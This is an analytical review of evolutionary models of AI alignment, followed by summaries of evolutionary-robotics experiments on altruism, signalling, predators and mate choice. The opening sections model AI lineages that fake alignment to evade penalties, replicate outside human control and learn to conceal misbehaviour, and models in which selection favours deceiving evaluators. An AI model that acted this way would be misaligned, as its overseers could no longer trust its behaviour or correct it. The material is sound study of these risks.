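Finding out which AI systems have been helpful takes effort. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people inherit a tendency to make this effort and target their help at those systems, while others help AI systems indiscriminately. If everybody benefits equally from well-behaved AI, targeting is a public good, since people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Those who contribute have fewer descendants than those who don't, so targeting dies out however common it was at first, and so does AI alignment.

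Targeting can survive if the people who do it keep some of the benefit and enough people do it from the start. In the example with p = 0.02, c = 0.1 and no self-repair, suppose targeters never make mistakes and everyone else restores instances at random. Selection then favours alignment only if more than 71% of people are targeters. Below that level, targeting benefits no one, so it can't spread.

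As a forecast, this is probably the weakest part of the paper. People don't need to inherit a habit of checking AI systems, since they can learn to do it, pay others to do it or require it by law. Human generations last 25 to 30 years, so genetic change is also far too slow to matter here. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on genes, because companies and governments may each prefer that someone else pay for careful evaluation.

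### Penalties and false compliance

People can also restrict the copying of AI systems they judge to be self-directed. To study this, Lo and Zhao leave out failures and rewards and compare four heritable types. The first is self-directed, and the second is compliant, meaning it actually helps people. The third is self-directed but spends resources on appearing aligned, and the fourth spends resources on replicating outside human control.

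In the example, helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, faking uses 15% and escaping uses 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the self-directed and compliant instances, while the fakers and escapers always avoid the penalty. The table shows how many copies each type leaves relative to a self-directed instance without penalties.

| Share of copies the penalty removes | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
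|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

A 10% penalty is too weak to stop self-directed instances from doing best. At 30%, compliant instances do best. At 90%, fakers do best, because evaluators sometimes penalise compliant instances by mistake and the penalty is now severe. Compliant instances do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

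Better evaluation widens this range. If evaluators never misjudged compliant instances, even a very harsh penalty would favour compliance, as long as faking used more resources than helping. If faking uses fewer resources than helping, no penalty can make compliance the best option. This may well be the usual case, since a faker only has to satisfy the evaluator. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which AI models penalised for visible misbehaviour learned to conceal it.

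Alignment established through penalties may not last once the penalties are removed. If people then help AIs regardless of alignment, and fully aligned AIs spend 5% of their resources helping people, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation.

If people continue to target their help, the change is much slower. In three sets of simulations, the average aligned share was at least 87% over the first human generation after controls ended, although its long-run values were between 20% and 48%. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those values. Good behaviour soon after people relax their controls is therefore weak evidence about how AI systems will eventually behave.

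People can enforce penalties only if they can manage without the AI systems they are restricting. Lo and Zhao also apply the insurance argument to this independence, because it uses resources and helps only when AI fails. If AI fails in 6% of human generations, and independence reduces a person's offspring by 30%, selection favours independence 20% of the time (0.06/0.3). More reliable AI would lower that figure, and people would gradually lose the ability to control AI.

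### Enough alignment for people to survive

Selection on AI lineages maximises the growth of AI, so the alignment it favours may not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao write human population growth as

γ + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

where γ is the growth rate without AI, β₊ is the benefit from aligned activity and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. Λ measures people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If exposure can increase without limit, AI does more good than harm only when f exceeds β₋/(β₊ + β₋).

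If aligned activity does as much good as self-directed activity does harm, the required share is 50%. The share of about 15% in the earlier example would be enough only if aligned activity did about six times as much good as self-directed activity did harm, and the share of 4% would be enough only if it did about 26 times as much.

In these equations, falling short of the required share can lead to human extinction only if AI can grow fast enough without human help. When AI can't restore itself, a shrinking human population restores fewer instances, so the AI population collapses after failures. The human population then recovers.

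Where AI can do that, luck may decide the result. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same parameters and starting point, in which a larger human population could give more help and so favour more alignment. In 52% of them, alignment reached the required level within ten human generations, and both populations grew from then on. One run that turned out well for people had five failures in the first human generation, which slowed the growth of AI and gave people time to build up their capacity to help. A run that turned out badly had only one failure in that generation.

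These results about human survival are less secure than the formula for the aligned share, which doesn't depend on β₊ or β₋. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed activity reduces human population growth, without deriving this from a model of work, food or resources. An AI system that spent all its revenue on copying itself might do no harm, or even benefit its paying customers. If self-directed activity does people no harm, the required share is zero.

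### Independent copies, slow selection and missing data

The formula for the aligned share also assumes that instances of a lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. But copies of one AI model might all react the same way to the same circumstances. Then a lineage can't spread its risks, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With p = 0.02, c = 0.1 and no self-repair, targeting accuracy would have to exceed about 99.4% for selection to favour alignment, compared with 85.5% for independent copies. The independence assumption is more plausible for separately deployed copies than for a large system that acts as a unit.

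Selection may also be too slow for the optimum to matter. At 95% accuracy in the same example, the lineage with the best aligned share gains about 1.1% per generation on one that never helps. If the helping lineage starts at a hundredth of the other's size, it needs at least 400 generations on average to catch up. Even with a new generation every three months, that would take at least a century, and people will probably have changed the technology and the rules many times by then.

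Learning could shorten this wait. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares selection alone with two alternatives. In the first, agents pass on what they have learned. In the second, they also generate variants of themselves and keep those they judge best. When learning is effective enough, each addition makes adaptation faster. But if the agents judge by the wrong standard, generating more variants only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection by actual results can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

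Nobody has fitted the model of humans and AI to data, and there is no record of shared AI failures from which to estimate p. Lo and Zhao instead tried 400,000 random combinations of parameters, with no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of them. Adding rewards of B = 0.2 raised this to 36.4%. Without rewards, it rose to 99.7% when they assumed more frequent failures, more accurate targeting, help that used fewer resources and a lower required share, all at once. These percentages depend almost entirely on the parameter ranges Lo and Zhao chose, so they are not estimates of the chance that people will survive.

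### Related models with different results

Brennan and colleagues are more optimistic about how much good conduct selection can produce. In their model, the best share for each action equals how often people reward it. If people never reward the task action in some situation, selection removes it completely from that situation.

The difference comes from what happens to badly behaved copies. In their model, a copy that takes the unrewarded action leaves no offspring, whereas self-directed instances in Lo and Zhao's model do very well in every normal generation. The two results agree when helping uses up almost all of an instance's resources, because p/c is then close to p, the frequency of failures.

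Brennan and colleagues also show how later training can undo good behaviour. Their learning agent counts how often the environment has rewarded each action. If its developers move it to a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, each exposure pushes it back towards finishing the task. A complete reversal takes more exposures if the agent has had more experience with people, but violations can begin well before then. This training can't weaken a built-in prohibition, but such a prohibition can't adapt if the rule turns out to be wrong.

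In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026), coexistence depends more on the starting point. The simulations track human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict as four linked quantities. From a grid of starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7% to a state with little benefit to either side. Domination came mainly from starting with highly developed AI. The coexistence index was 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.352 with excessive governance and 0.320 with no governance.

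Control can be too strong in both Chakraborty's simulations and Lo and Zhao's model, but for different reasons. In the simulations, excessive governance holds back useful AI development, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model, harsh penalties favour fakers. Chakraborty also treats AI as a whole, without competing lineages, so no lineage can benefit from what people give back to AI while leaving others to do the helping. This free-riding is what makes alignment hard to sustain in Lo and Zhao's model.

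The sharpest disagreement is with *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), which models AI systems that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each system gets, and that amount sets its fitness. Harris shows that fitness need not rise in this process, but that it approaches its highest reachable value if that value is finite and every system has some minimum chance of producing a copy that only ever copies itself.

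Harris then supposes that a system's fitness is the sum of its gains from being useful and from deceiving its evaluators. If usefulness can add up to 10 and deception up to 3, a maximally useful system scores 10 if it is honest and 13 if it also deceives as much as it can, so evolution pushes both qualities to their maximum. Harris assumes that the two evolve independently and that deception doesn't reduce usefulness. If it did, deceptive systems might not outcompete honest ones.

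Harris concludes that reproduction should perhaps depend on objective criteria, such as scores on computing tasks, rather than on human judgment. This would remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, though Harris accepts that systems may still exploit flaws in the tests. But Lo and Zhao's model relies on people to judge which systems have helped them, since nothing else in it favours alignment. Brennan and colleagues also found that selection eliminates good conduct when an automatic test checks only whether a task is finished.

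Much therefore depends on how easily AI systems can fool the people who reward them. Lo and Zhao assume that fakers can deceive the evaluators who impose penalties, but not the people who later decide which instances to restore. If fakers could deceive both, targeting accuracy would fall as faking spread. In the example with p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, selection would stop favouring helping people at all once accuracy dropped to 85.5%.

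## Experiments with robots evolved to forage, signal and flee

Experimenters can repeat the evolution of simulated robots under different conditions. They set relatedness, penalties and rewards by hand, keep everything else the same, and see what has evolved a few hundred generations later. If the populations then differ by more than chance can explain, the settings caused the difference. Nobody can rerun the history of a family of AI models in a similar way, with more accurate human judges, to see whether the models turn out more helpful.

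### A test of Hamilton's rule

Under Hamilton's rule, altruism is favoured when relatedness, r, exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, c/b. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, looked for that threshold in groups of eight simulated Alice robots, wheeled machines measuring 2 by 2 by 4 centimetres. Each group foraged in a square arena, 50 centimetres across, that contained eight food items. A robot earned a reward by pushing an item to the arena's one white wall.

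A neural network controlled each robot, and 33 genes set the strengths of its 33 connections. It took input from four infrared distance sensors and two light sensors. Two of its outputs drove the wheels. A third determined whether the reward for a delivered item went to the robot that had pushed it or was split equally among the other seven. Waibel and colleagues measured altruism as the proportion of delivered items that robots shared in this way.

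A robot received a reward of c for each item it kept. For each item it shared, it received nothing and the other seven robots divided a reward of b. When c/b was 0.25, a robot that shared an item gave up one unit of reward, and the others divided four.

Waibel and colleagues used cloning to set the relatedness (r) within groups of eight robots. Eight copies of one genome gave r = 1, and eight genomes drawn at random gave r = 0. Mixing clones of different robots gave values in between. In a group with seven copies of one genome and one outsider, a robot picked at random has a 7/8 chance of being one of the seven, and six of its seven companions are then its clones, so r is about 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75. Groups with six copies of one genome and one each of two others had an r of about 0.54, and groups with three, three and two copies of three genomes had an r of about 0.25.

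Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. In every generation, each group foraged ten times for a minute each time, and a robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to the rewards it ended up with, including those it got from others. Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness with five cost-benefit ratios and ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 500 evolutionary runs.

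The robots started with random genes and shared about half of their items. When r was greater than c/b, altruism rose until they shared nearly everything. When r was smaller, altruism fell close to zero. Mutation maintained a few exceptions in both cases, with fewer the further r was from c/b. When r equalled c/b, sharing an item and keeping it were equally good for the genes involved. Altruism then stayed near half on average, though individual populations drifted far from it in either direction.

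Results in this field are rarely this clean, and the set-up partly explains why these are. The experimenters wrote b and c into the fitness formula and made the rewards simply add up, so the experiment avoids the disputed cases in which one agent's help is useless without another's. Hamilton's rule usually comes with the assumption that mutations have small, independent effects, but it predicted the outcome here even though many mutations did not. When Waibel and colleagues made single moderate mutations in several thousand evolved robots, foraging performance changed by more than a quarter in over 40% of them, and in nearly 60% the effect of a mutation depended on another gene.

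Helping was a single output that could be on or off, so the robots did not have to work out how to help. They also could not choose whom to help, because they all looked alike, started each trial in random positions and had no memory of earlier encounters. An outsider in a group with seven clones got the same share of every gift as the clones did.

In other experiments, robots had to move to help each other. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes a version of the token experiment in which every token was too heavy for one robot to push, and the robots evolved to push tokens jointly. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, each robot worked alongside either a clone or a random partner, with ten runs of 500 generations for each arrangement. The clones evolved a high rate of helping. The unrelated robots became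 efficient foragers, but they helped less often than they did by accident when they could not see their partner, so selection had apparently made them avoid helping.

### Signals that help and signals that mislead

Robots can also share information. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten simulated robots in an arena three metres square, with a food source and a poison source near opposite corners. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each one. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was on food and lost one if it was on poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. The light used no energy and earned no points. But only eight robots could fit at the food, so a robot that drew others there might lose its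 place.

Floreano and colleagues varied whether the robots in a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether the parents of the next generation were the best 200 of the 1,000 robots or all the robots in the best 20 of the 100 colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations, alongside control runs with no blue light.

In three of the four combinations, the lights improved foraging. Among clones selected by colony, the robots in 12 populations lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. Populations that signalled at the food scored about 260 on average, compared with 197 for those that signalled at the poison.

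Unrelated robots also evolved useful signals when selection was by colony. All ten robots in a colony then had the same chance of reproducing, so a robot that gave up its place at the food lost nothing relative to its neighbours, and it gained whenever the colony's average rose. In fitness terms this is cooperation rather than altruism, so it is consistent with Hamilton's rule even though relatedness (r) was zero.

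Misleading signals evolved among unrelated robots when selection acted on individuals. These robots lit up when they were far from the food, and their colonies foraged worse than colonies without lights. In 17 of the 20 populations, the robots still approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues think this attraction evolved before the misleading signals. Early robots flashed at random, but because they gathered at the food, most of the light was there, and approaching it helped other robots find food. Lighting up elsewhere then drew competitors away. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if following the light no longer helped.

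Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this kind of population generation by generation, again with 100 groups of ten unrelated robots and 20 replicates. They first forced the robots to flash at random half the time. Blue light soon became denser around the food, and after generation nine the robots were reliably attracted to the light. In a separate experiment, they let the flashing evolve.

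To measure how much the light gave away, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked the quarters by how much blue light they contained, and recorded how often the food lay in each. If p₁ to p₄ are those four proportions, the information is

I = 1 − H/log 4, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + p₄ log p₄)

so that I is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if the light always shows where it is. When flashing could evolve, I peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. That is about what one gets if the food lies in the bluest quarter 52% of the time, where chance would give 25%, and the other three quarters share the rest equally. Over the next 30 generations it dropped sharply, because the robots flashed less, above all near the food.

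The robots never completely stopped flashing near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up there, but 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there, and on average the robots were still slightly attracted to blue. As flashing near the food became less common, the light revealed less about where the food was, so other robots responded to it less and a robot lost less by flashing there. Selection against flashing became so weak that mutation could maintain it. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment, flashing near the food fell by a third. The light still revealed as much as before, because the robots foraged better and more of them crowded around the food.

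Close kin don't always evolve to signal. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved pairs of simulated robots that shared a genome and a score, which ought to favour honest signals. A robot could detect the feeding zone only when it was on top of it, and it could send a one-bit signal whose direction its partner could sense. When Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass that pointed to the food, signalling disappeared by generation 90.

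Without the compass, one run evolved a signal that meant a robot was on the food. Another evolved a beacon that robots kept on almost all the time they were away from the food, and the third evolved no signal. All three pairs spent between 57% and 60% of their time feeding. The same three strategies appeared in three runs in a larger arena, where the pair with the food signal fed for 55% of the time, the pair with no signal for 39% and the pair with the beacon for 23%. Only one run used the compass, and three runs are too few to estimate how often each strategy evolves. Still, the large effect of the compass suggests that robots signal only information their partners can't get for themselves.

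Montes-Gonzalez also gave the robots ready-made reflexes for exploring and for avoiding obstacles. Even when the strength of the reflexes could evolve, the robots spent only about 36% of their time feeding. One problem was that the avoidance reflex treated the partner as an obstacle, and selection weakened that reflex in all three runs.

### Fear of predators

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) adds predators to the simulation, with up to 50 of them sharing a flat world with up to 450 prey. Prey eat food that appears on the ground, and a predator that catches a prey absorbs 60% of the prey's energy. Agents with plenty of energy are likely to reproduce, without a mate, and those with little are likely to die, so selection happens without an explicit fitness score.

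Each agent inherits four numbers between −10 and 10, which set how rewarding it is to eat, to move, to see prey and to see predators. It is born with a random neural network and learns its behaviour during its life by reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to reward become more frequent. If a prey's number for seeing predators is negative, Kanagawa and Doya call this fear, meaning only that the agent learns to avoid predators. The agents' sensors register predators and prey separately, so the agents don't have to evolve a way to recognise predators.

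Kanagawa and Doya varied how dangerous the predators were by changing the size of their mouths, the portion of the front of the body that could catch prey. Prey evolved stronger fear when predators had larger mouths. With medium mouths, prey that feared predators lived alongside prey that found them rewarding, and which kind was more common varied between runs. Prey that were attracted to predators followed close behind them, where the predators could not see or bite them. Finding other prey rewarding seemed to matter more for survival than fear did, since prey with this trait formed groups and predators caught them less often. In some runs, a more fearful line later replaced a sociable, fairly fearless one.

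Fear did not always increase with danger. It evolved more reliably when the predators could not evolve and were therefore bad at chasing, probably because prey that fled from them could escape. When Kanagawa and Doya supplied more food, the number of predators rose but a smaller proportion of the prey feared them.

Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with stationary pits that took energy from any agent that touched them. In the first version of the study, a pit took 50 units, which was often fatal. In a later version it took 10, and some agents survived three or four collisions. Agents did not evolve to fear the pits in either version. In the later version, all five populations that avoided extinction evolved to find the sight of a pit rewarding. Uneaten food piled up around the pits, so agents benefited from going near them. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that predators produce fear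 because they hunt, kill and multiply. The pits differed from predators in all these respects, and also in where the food was, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

Prey may not evolve to flee, even from a moving predator. In *Boids of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a simulated predator always attacked the nearest member of a flock. In three of five trials, the most successful evolved prey kept their starting formation and moved straight ahead while the predator ate them one at a time.

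Predators with large mouths in Kanagawa and Doya's world also evolved a lower, and even negative, reward for eating. In one run that ended in extinction, the predators had a strong appetite shortly before the prey population collapsed and the predators starved. Kanagawa and Doya think a weak appetite may keep hunting sustainable. But a greedy predator can leave more offspring than its restrained neighbours until the prey run out. A simpler possible explanation for the weak appetite is that a predator with a big enough mouth catches prey without trying very hard.

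### Attack in large worlds with no set goal

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, removed learning as well as scoring. Aaron Walsman led the project at Harvard's Kempner Institute. The agents live on a grid and need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. An agent that has collected enough can make a mutated copy of itself, and behaviour changes only through mutation. The largest world had about a million cells and more than 60,000 agents.

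Agents could attack from the start, so the experiment measured how often they came to do so. An attack killed every agent in the three-by-three block of cells in front of the attacker, and the victims' resources fell to the ground, where the attacker could eat them. Some agents could see the seven-by-seven block of cells around them, while others were blind and sensed only their own cell and a compass direction. The table gives averages over four runs for each kind of world, but the figures for blind agents in the smallest world exclude one run in which the population died out.

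| Width of world in cells | Actions that were attacks, sighted | Kills per attack, sighted | Actions that were attacks, blind | Kills per attack, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.5% | 0.73 | 6.5% | 0.24 |
| 512 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| 256 | 1.4% | 0.76 | 2.1% | 0.69 |
| 128 | 1.1% | 0.78 | 1.1% | 0.86 |

Sighted agents seldom attacked but usually killed something when they did, and the size of the world made little difference to them. Blind agents attacked more often in larger worlds and mostly missed. Bejjani and colleagues reasonably describe the sighted agents' behaviour as specialised predation, but the sighted populations were not necessarily more violent. In the largest world, multiplying attack frequency by kills per attack gives roughly 11 kills per thousand actions among sighted agents and 15 among blind ones. The sighted populations were also nearly three times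 as large, because their members found food more efficiently. The blind agents' kill rates are hard to interpret, since these agents sometimes crowded together, where a single attack could kill several.

When Bejjani and colleagues halved the weapon's damage, so that one attack no longer killed a healthy agent, attacks became much rarer and the population grew. Halving the damage again had little further effect. This fits the Hawk-Dove game, because an agent that kills with one attack doesn't risk being hurt in return.

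World size had a clearer effect on whether populations survived. In a separate set of 192 runs without attacks, populations on a grid 128 cells wide died out at about 25 times the rate of those on a grid 512 cells wide. Walsman explains in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that with a larger population "you're less likely to get wiped out by something pathological early on". A small experiment in which aggression or cooperation does not evolve may therefore have ended too soon to be informative.

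### People outside the arena

These experiments show that relatedness, the level of selection, the usefulness of information and the deadliness of an attack can each change how agents treat one another. Because the agents evolved in environments without people, the results don't show how they would treat a human.

Waibel and colleagues' robots could share but had no way to attack, while Bejjani and colleagues' agents could attack but had no action for sharing. Each population could evolve only towards more or less of what its designers had made possible, so ranking the populations by kindness would be a mistake.

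If a person had stepped into one of the arenas, the Alice robots would presumably have detected the person's shoe as another robot, because they distinguished robots from food with a sensor mounted higher than the rest. They could not have given the person any rewards, because a robot could share only with the other seven members of its group. The person could, however, have seen the robots' blue lights. Following them would have led to the food among clones that signalled there, but the wrong way among unrelated competitors.

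If people were present for many generations, the outcome would depend on their role. A person who took up one of the eight places at the food would be another competitor to mislead. If a colony's score included how well the person did, selection by colony should favour signals that also helped the person, even without relatedness. People who regularly destroyed robots would be like the predators, to which fear and following close behind were both workable responses.

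## Experiments in which agents choose their mates

In the foraging and predator experiments, a program picked the parents or the agents reproduced alone, so no agent gained anything by being attractive. In a smaller group of experiments, mating depended on what the agents did. Most of these were about how agents find or attract partners, and few recorded whether the agents helped or harmed each other.

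### Waiting for a partner to turn around

Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, simulated Cyber Rodents, two-wheeled robots that had to find energy and mates. Four robots shared an arena 2.5 metres square with 4 to 16 batteries. To mate, two robots had to face each other at close range and exchange genomes by infrared. Each partner could then have offspring, with a probability that rose with its own energy level. The simulation used no score to choose which robots reproduced. Twenty controllers took turns driving each robot, and the next twenty were picked at random from the offspring of the previous twenty.

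Each robot had a red face and a green lamp on its tail. At every step, its controller added up five weighted inputs: a constant, the robot's energy, and the closeness of the nearest battery, tail-lamp and face. If the total was above zero, the robot tried to mate; otherwise, it looked for food. The robots learned both skills from scratch during their lives, while evolution set the five weights.

Nearly all the robots evolved to approach a battery if they saw only a battery, and to mate if they saw only a face. When foragers saw a battery and another robot's back, they went for the battery. Trackers with enough energy instead stayed behind the other robot and waited for it to turn around.

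After 1,000 generations, 33 of the 70 populations consisted of foragers, 28 consisted of trackers and 9 contained both. The amount of food had no detectable effect on which strategy evolved. Although few populations were mixed, a mixed population had the most offspring at four of the seven food levels.

To see whether such a mix was stable, Elfwing and Doya took robots from one mixed population and varied the share of each type, repeating each test 100 times. Foragers mated about 10 times in their lives when there were no trackers, and almost 13 times when trackers made up 87.5% of the population. The number of matings varied less for trackers, from 12 to 13. Foragers had slightly more energy when they mated, 81% of the maximum compared with 77% for trackers, so each mating was more likely to give them offspring.

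Foragers and trackers left equal numbers of offspring when foragers made up about 25% of the population, or one robot in each group of four. Foragers did better than trackers below that share and worse above it, so neither type could displace the other. Hawks and doves can coexist for the same reason.

Foragers benefit because two robots must be face to face to mate, and waiting for that takes time. In the mixed population, trackers spent 21.5% of their lives waiting and foragers spent 0.6%. A forager can keep eating while three trackers reposition themselves as it moves. Elfwing and Doya call the foragers parasitic and liken them to cheats.

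The stable mix of foragers and trackers averaged about 20 offspring per robot, roughly the same as a population of trackers alone, so a few foragers did the group little harm. A population of foragers alone averaged only about 16, because none of them waited.

The mix also depended on how the genomes were arranged. The five genes for mating strategy were together at the start of a 51-gene genome, and parents' genomes seldom recombined, so only 0.8% of offspring inherited a blend of two strategies. With more recombination, the two types might have merged.

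Neither strategy is mate choice, because the robots reacted to whichever partner was nearest. The trackers' waiting benefited their partners, so it counts as cooperation in the broad sense, but it also gained the trackers matings. This evolved behaviour also illustrates Bredeche and colleagues' warning that selection can favour behaviour that increases encounters between robots, regardless of its other effects.

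### Mating rules and population size

The number of Cyber Rodent controllers stayed the same from generation to generation, however often they mated. Peterson and colleagues let the number of their four-legged ARIEL robots change with mating, and all the runs with age-based deaths ended early.

In another experiment, each robot started with 100 units of energy, lost 5 per generation, used more when it mated, and died when it had none left. Robots could mate only inside circular zones with a radius of two metres, and a zone moved as soon as a pair had mated in it. The number of zones largely determined what happened to the population.

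| Mating zones | Populations that died out | Populations that outgrew the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 94% | 6% |
| 13 | 81% | 19% |
| 15 | 45% | 55% |
| 17 | 15% | 85% |

Peterson and colleagues put the tipping point at about 14.7 zones. Populations near that point were about equally likely to die out or to reach the limit of 100 robots, rather than settle at a moderate size. When the robots instead steered towards their nearest neighbour and mated with it, every population outgrew the limit in fewer than ten generations.

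A third death rule made crowding dangerous. A robot on its own had a 1% chance of dying in each generation, and this rose to almost 11% in a dense crowd. Under this rule, 262 of 270 populations lasted 100 generations, but the robots became worse at walking. Peterson and colleagues think the good walkers reached the mating zones and died in the crowds there. Harmful mutations may also have accumulated because walking well no longer helped much.

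None of these robots had evolved mate preferences, and the experiment measured walking and population size, not whether the robots helped or harmed each other. But the results suggest that a population in such a world may collapse or explode long before mate preferences have time to evolve.

### Large males, small males and shoving

A doctoral project from Doya's laboratory comes closest to combining mate choice with fighting. Rahman (2020), in *Identifying the Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Alternative Reproductive Tactics*, simulated 50 male and 50 female robots in an arena 15 metres square. A robot could look for food, try to mate, wait, or approach the nearest robot and push it on contact. Larger robots pushed harder, so they could shove others away from food or mates.

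The robots' growth rate and maximum size were heritable. Large robots needed more food, but their matings were more likely to produce offspring. Only females used energy to produce offspring. Rahman ran 450 populations for 700 generations each, varying the food supply, the ratio of males to females, and the energy females used each time they produced offspring, which ranged from 8 to 35 units.

In 57 populations, the males split into two genetically distinct types. In one of the most productive of these, which Rahman describes in detail, "dominant" males grew to more than 150 centimetres, while "sneakers" stayed below 25. Dominant males spent most of their time feeding and pushed small males away from females. Sneakers gathered around a dominant male and tried to mate with females that approached it. In another 55 populations, each male behaved like a sneaker while it was small and like a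 dominant male once it had grown. Two populations had a mixture of fixed and changing tactics.

The females in the detailed example moved towards large males and could push small ones away, so males had to deal with both choosy females and stronger rivals. A male could mate if its face was within 90 degrees of the female's, but beyond 75 degrees the simulation treated the female as facing away. Sneakers evolved to get around both obstacles by approaching through this 15-degree gap at the female's side. Rahman notes that the two types of male resemble those found in nature, but this manoeuvre probably depended on how the simulation defined a face.

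In Rahman's simulation, dominant males, which pushed others aside, coexisted stably with sneakers at 36% to 64%, because each type did better when it was rare. The Hawk-Dove game also predicts a stable mix, but there injuries from fighting limit the hawks. A push in Rahman's simulation could make a robot miss a meal or a mating but could not injure it, though large males did have to spend much of their lives feeding.

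It is hard to tell how aggressive these populations were. Rahman recorded how often robots chose to approach others, but robots used the same action to follow and to push. Sneakers spent more time approaching others than doing anything else, and they were too small to push a large robot away. Measuring aggression by approaches would probably lead us to conclude that the smallest and weakest males were the most aggressive.

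Females also split into two types in 27 populations. Large females fed more and had a few large, well-fed offspring, while small females mated more and had many small ones. The difference was in how they divided their time between feeding and mating, not in how they helped or fought one another.

### Displays that came to indicate quality

In Rahman's simulation, a male's size affected its success directly, so females had a reason to prefer large males from the start. In *Runaway Sexual Selection Leads to Good Genes*, Chandler, Ofria and Dworkin (2012) studied a display that at first indicated nothing. They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. Each program, or digital organism, has a genome of 200 instructions and earns extra processor time by performing logic operations. The population lives on a 60-by-60 grid, and each newborn goes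 to a random cell and replaces any organism already there.

Chandler and colleagues added males and females, and a display, which was a number that started at zero. One new instruction raised a male's display, and another made a female prefer males with larger displays. Each population began with one male and one female that could only reproduce, and evolved for at least 8,000 generations. They ran 20 populations for each combination of settings.

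When displays and preferences could both evolve, choosy females became more common than in populations where all males had the same display. Displays also grew larger than in populations where females couldn't choose. This is what Fisher's runaway process predicts. Choosiness became less common again if it took a lot of processor time.

Males with large displays also came to have better genes. In each population, Chandler and colleagues produced 10,000 offspring from random pairings and measured their viability, which excludes mating success and mostly reflects how well they gathered processor time and reproduced. Fathers with larger displays had more viable offspring on average. This link developed after the preference had spread.

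Zahavi's handicap principle would attribute the link between display and viability to the burden of displaying, since males had to run the display instruction repeatedly to reach a high number. Chandler and colleagues therefore replaced that instruction with one that immediately set the display to any number in the organism's memory. The link still evolved, even though a huge display now took almost no effort.

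The explanation seems to be that display and viability shared genes. When Chandler and colleagues made random single mutations in evolved males, the mutations tended to change both traits in the same direction. A male with damaged genes was therefore likely to have a smaller display, even though a large one carried little penalty. They suggest that selection favours displays that happen to share genes with viability, because females that prefer them have offspring that are both attractive and healthy.

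Populations with more choosy females had more reliable displays, which is consistent with choosiness making displays reliable but doesn't prove it. Preferences also arose unusually easily in Avida, where a single mutation almost anywhere in the genome could create one.

A reliable display of viability did not indicate kindness, because the measure of viability did not include how organisms treated each other. The most viable organisms were good at logic operations and copying themselves. Newborns killed the organisms they replaced, but this wasn't evolved aggression, because the software picked the cell each newborn took at random.

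### Preferences that changed direction

Before Geoffrey Miller argued that mate choice helped to make humans kind, he found in simulations that its effects could be erratic. In *Evolutionary wanderlust*, Miller and Todd (1993) simulated 100 individuals, each with two inherited traits that could represent, for example, antenna length and wing greenness. The values of these traits set each individual's position on a square map. Each individual also inherited a preference for mates that differed from its parent in a certain direction, such as having longer antennae and greener wings.

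To make the next generation, the program picks one individual as the mother and another as a possible father. The mother judges the father by this directional preference, while the father prefers mates that resemble its own parent. Multiplying their two levels of willingness gives the chance that they mate. If they don't, the program tries another father, up to 500 times.

All the preferences initially pointed towards the north-east corner of the map, and the population moved that way. The preferences later drifted in other directions, and the population followed. Preferences evolved towards the mates that were available while traits evolved towards what mates preferred, so each kept changing the other, with no fixed end point.

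Miller and Todd then added natural selection by making individuals closer to the south-west corner more likely to become possible parents. The population first moved north-east, against natural selection, for about a dozen generations before it turned back. It took about 200 generations to reach the favoured corner and stayed there for many more. But by generation 378 the preferences pointed in all directions, and around generation 400 most of them pointed north. By generation 450 the population had moved well away from the corner. When the preferences pointed south-west from the beginning, the population reached the corner within 50 generations, but it also eventually left.

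Some of this continued change was built into the simulation, because Miller and Todd gave the preferences a minimum strength, so individuals could not evolve to be content with mates that resembled their parents. Random drift also has a large effect in a population of only 100. Still, the simulation shows that a population can reach the traits that natural selection favours and then lose them because its mate preferences have changed.

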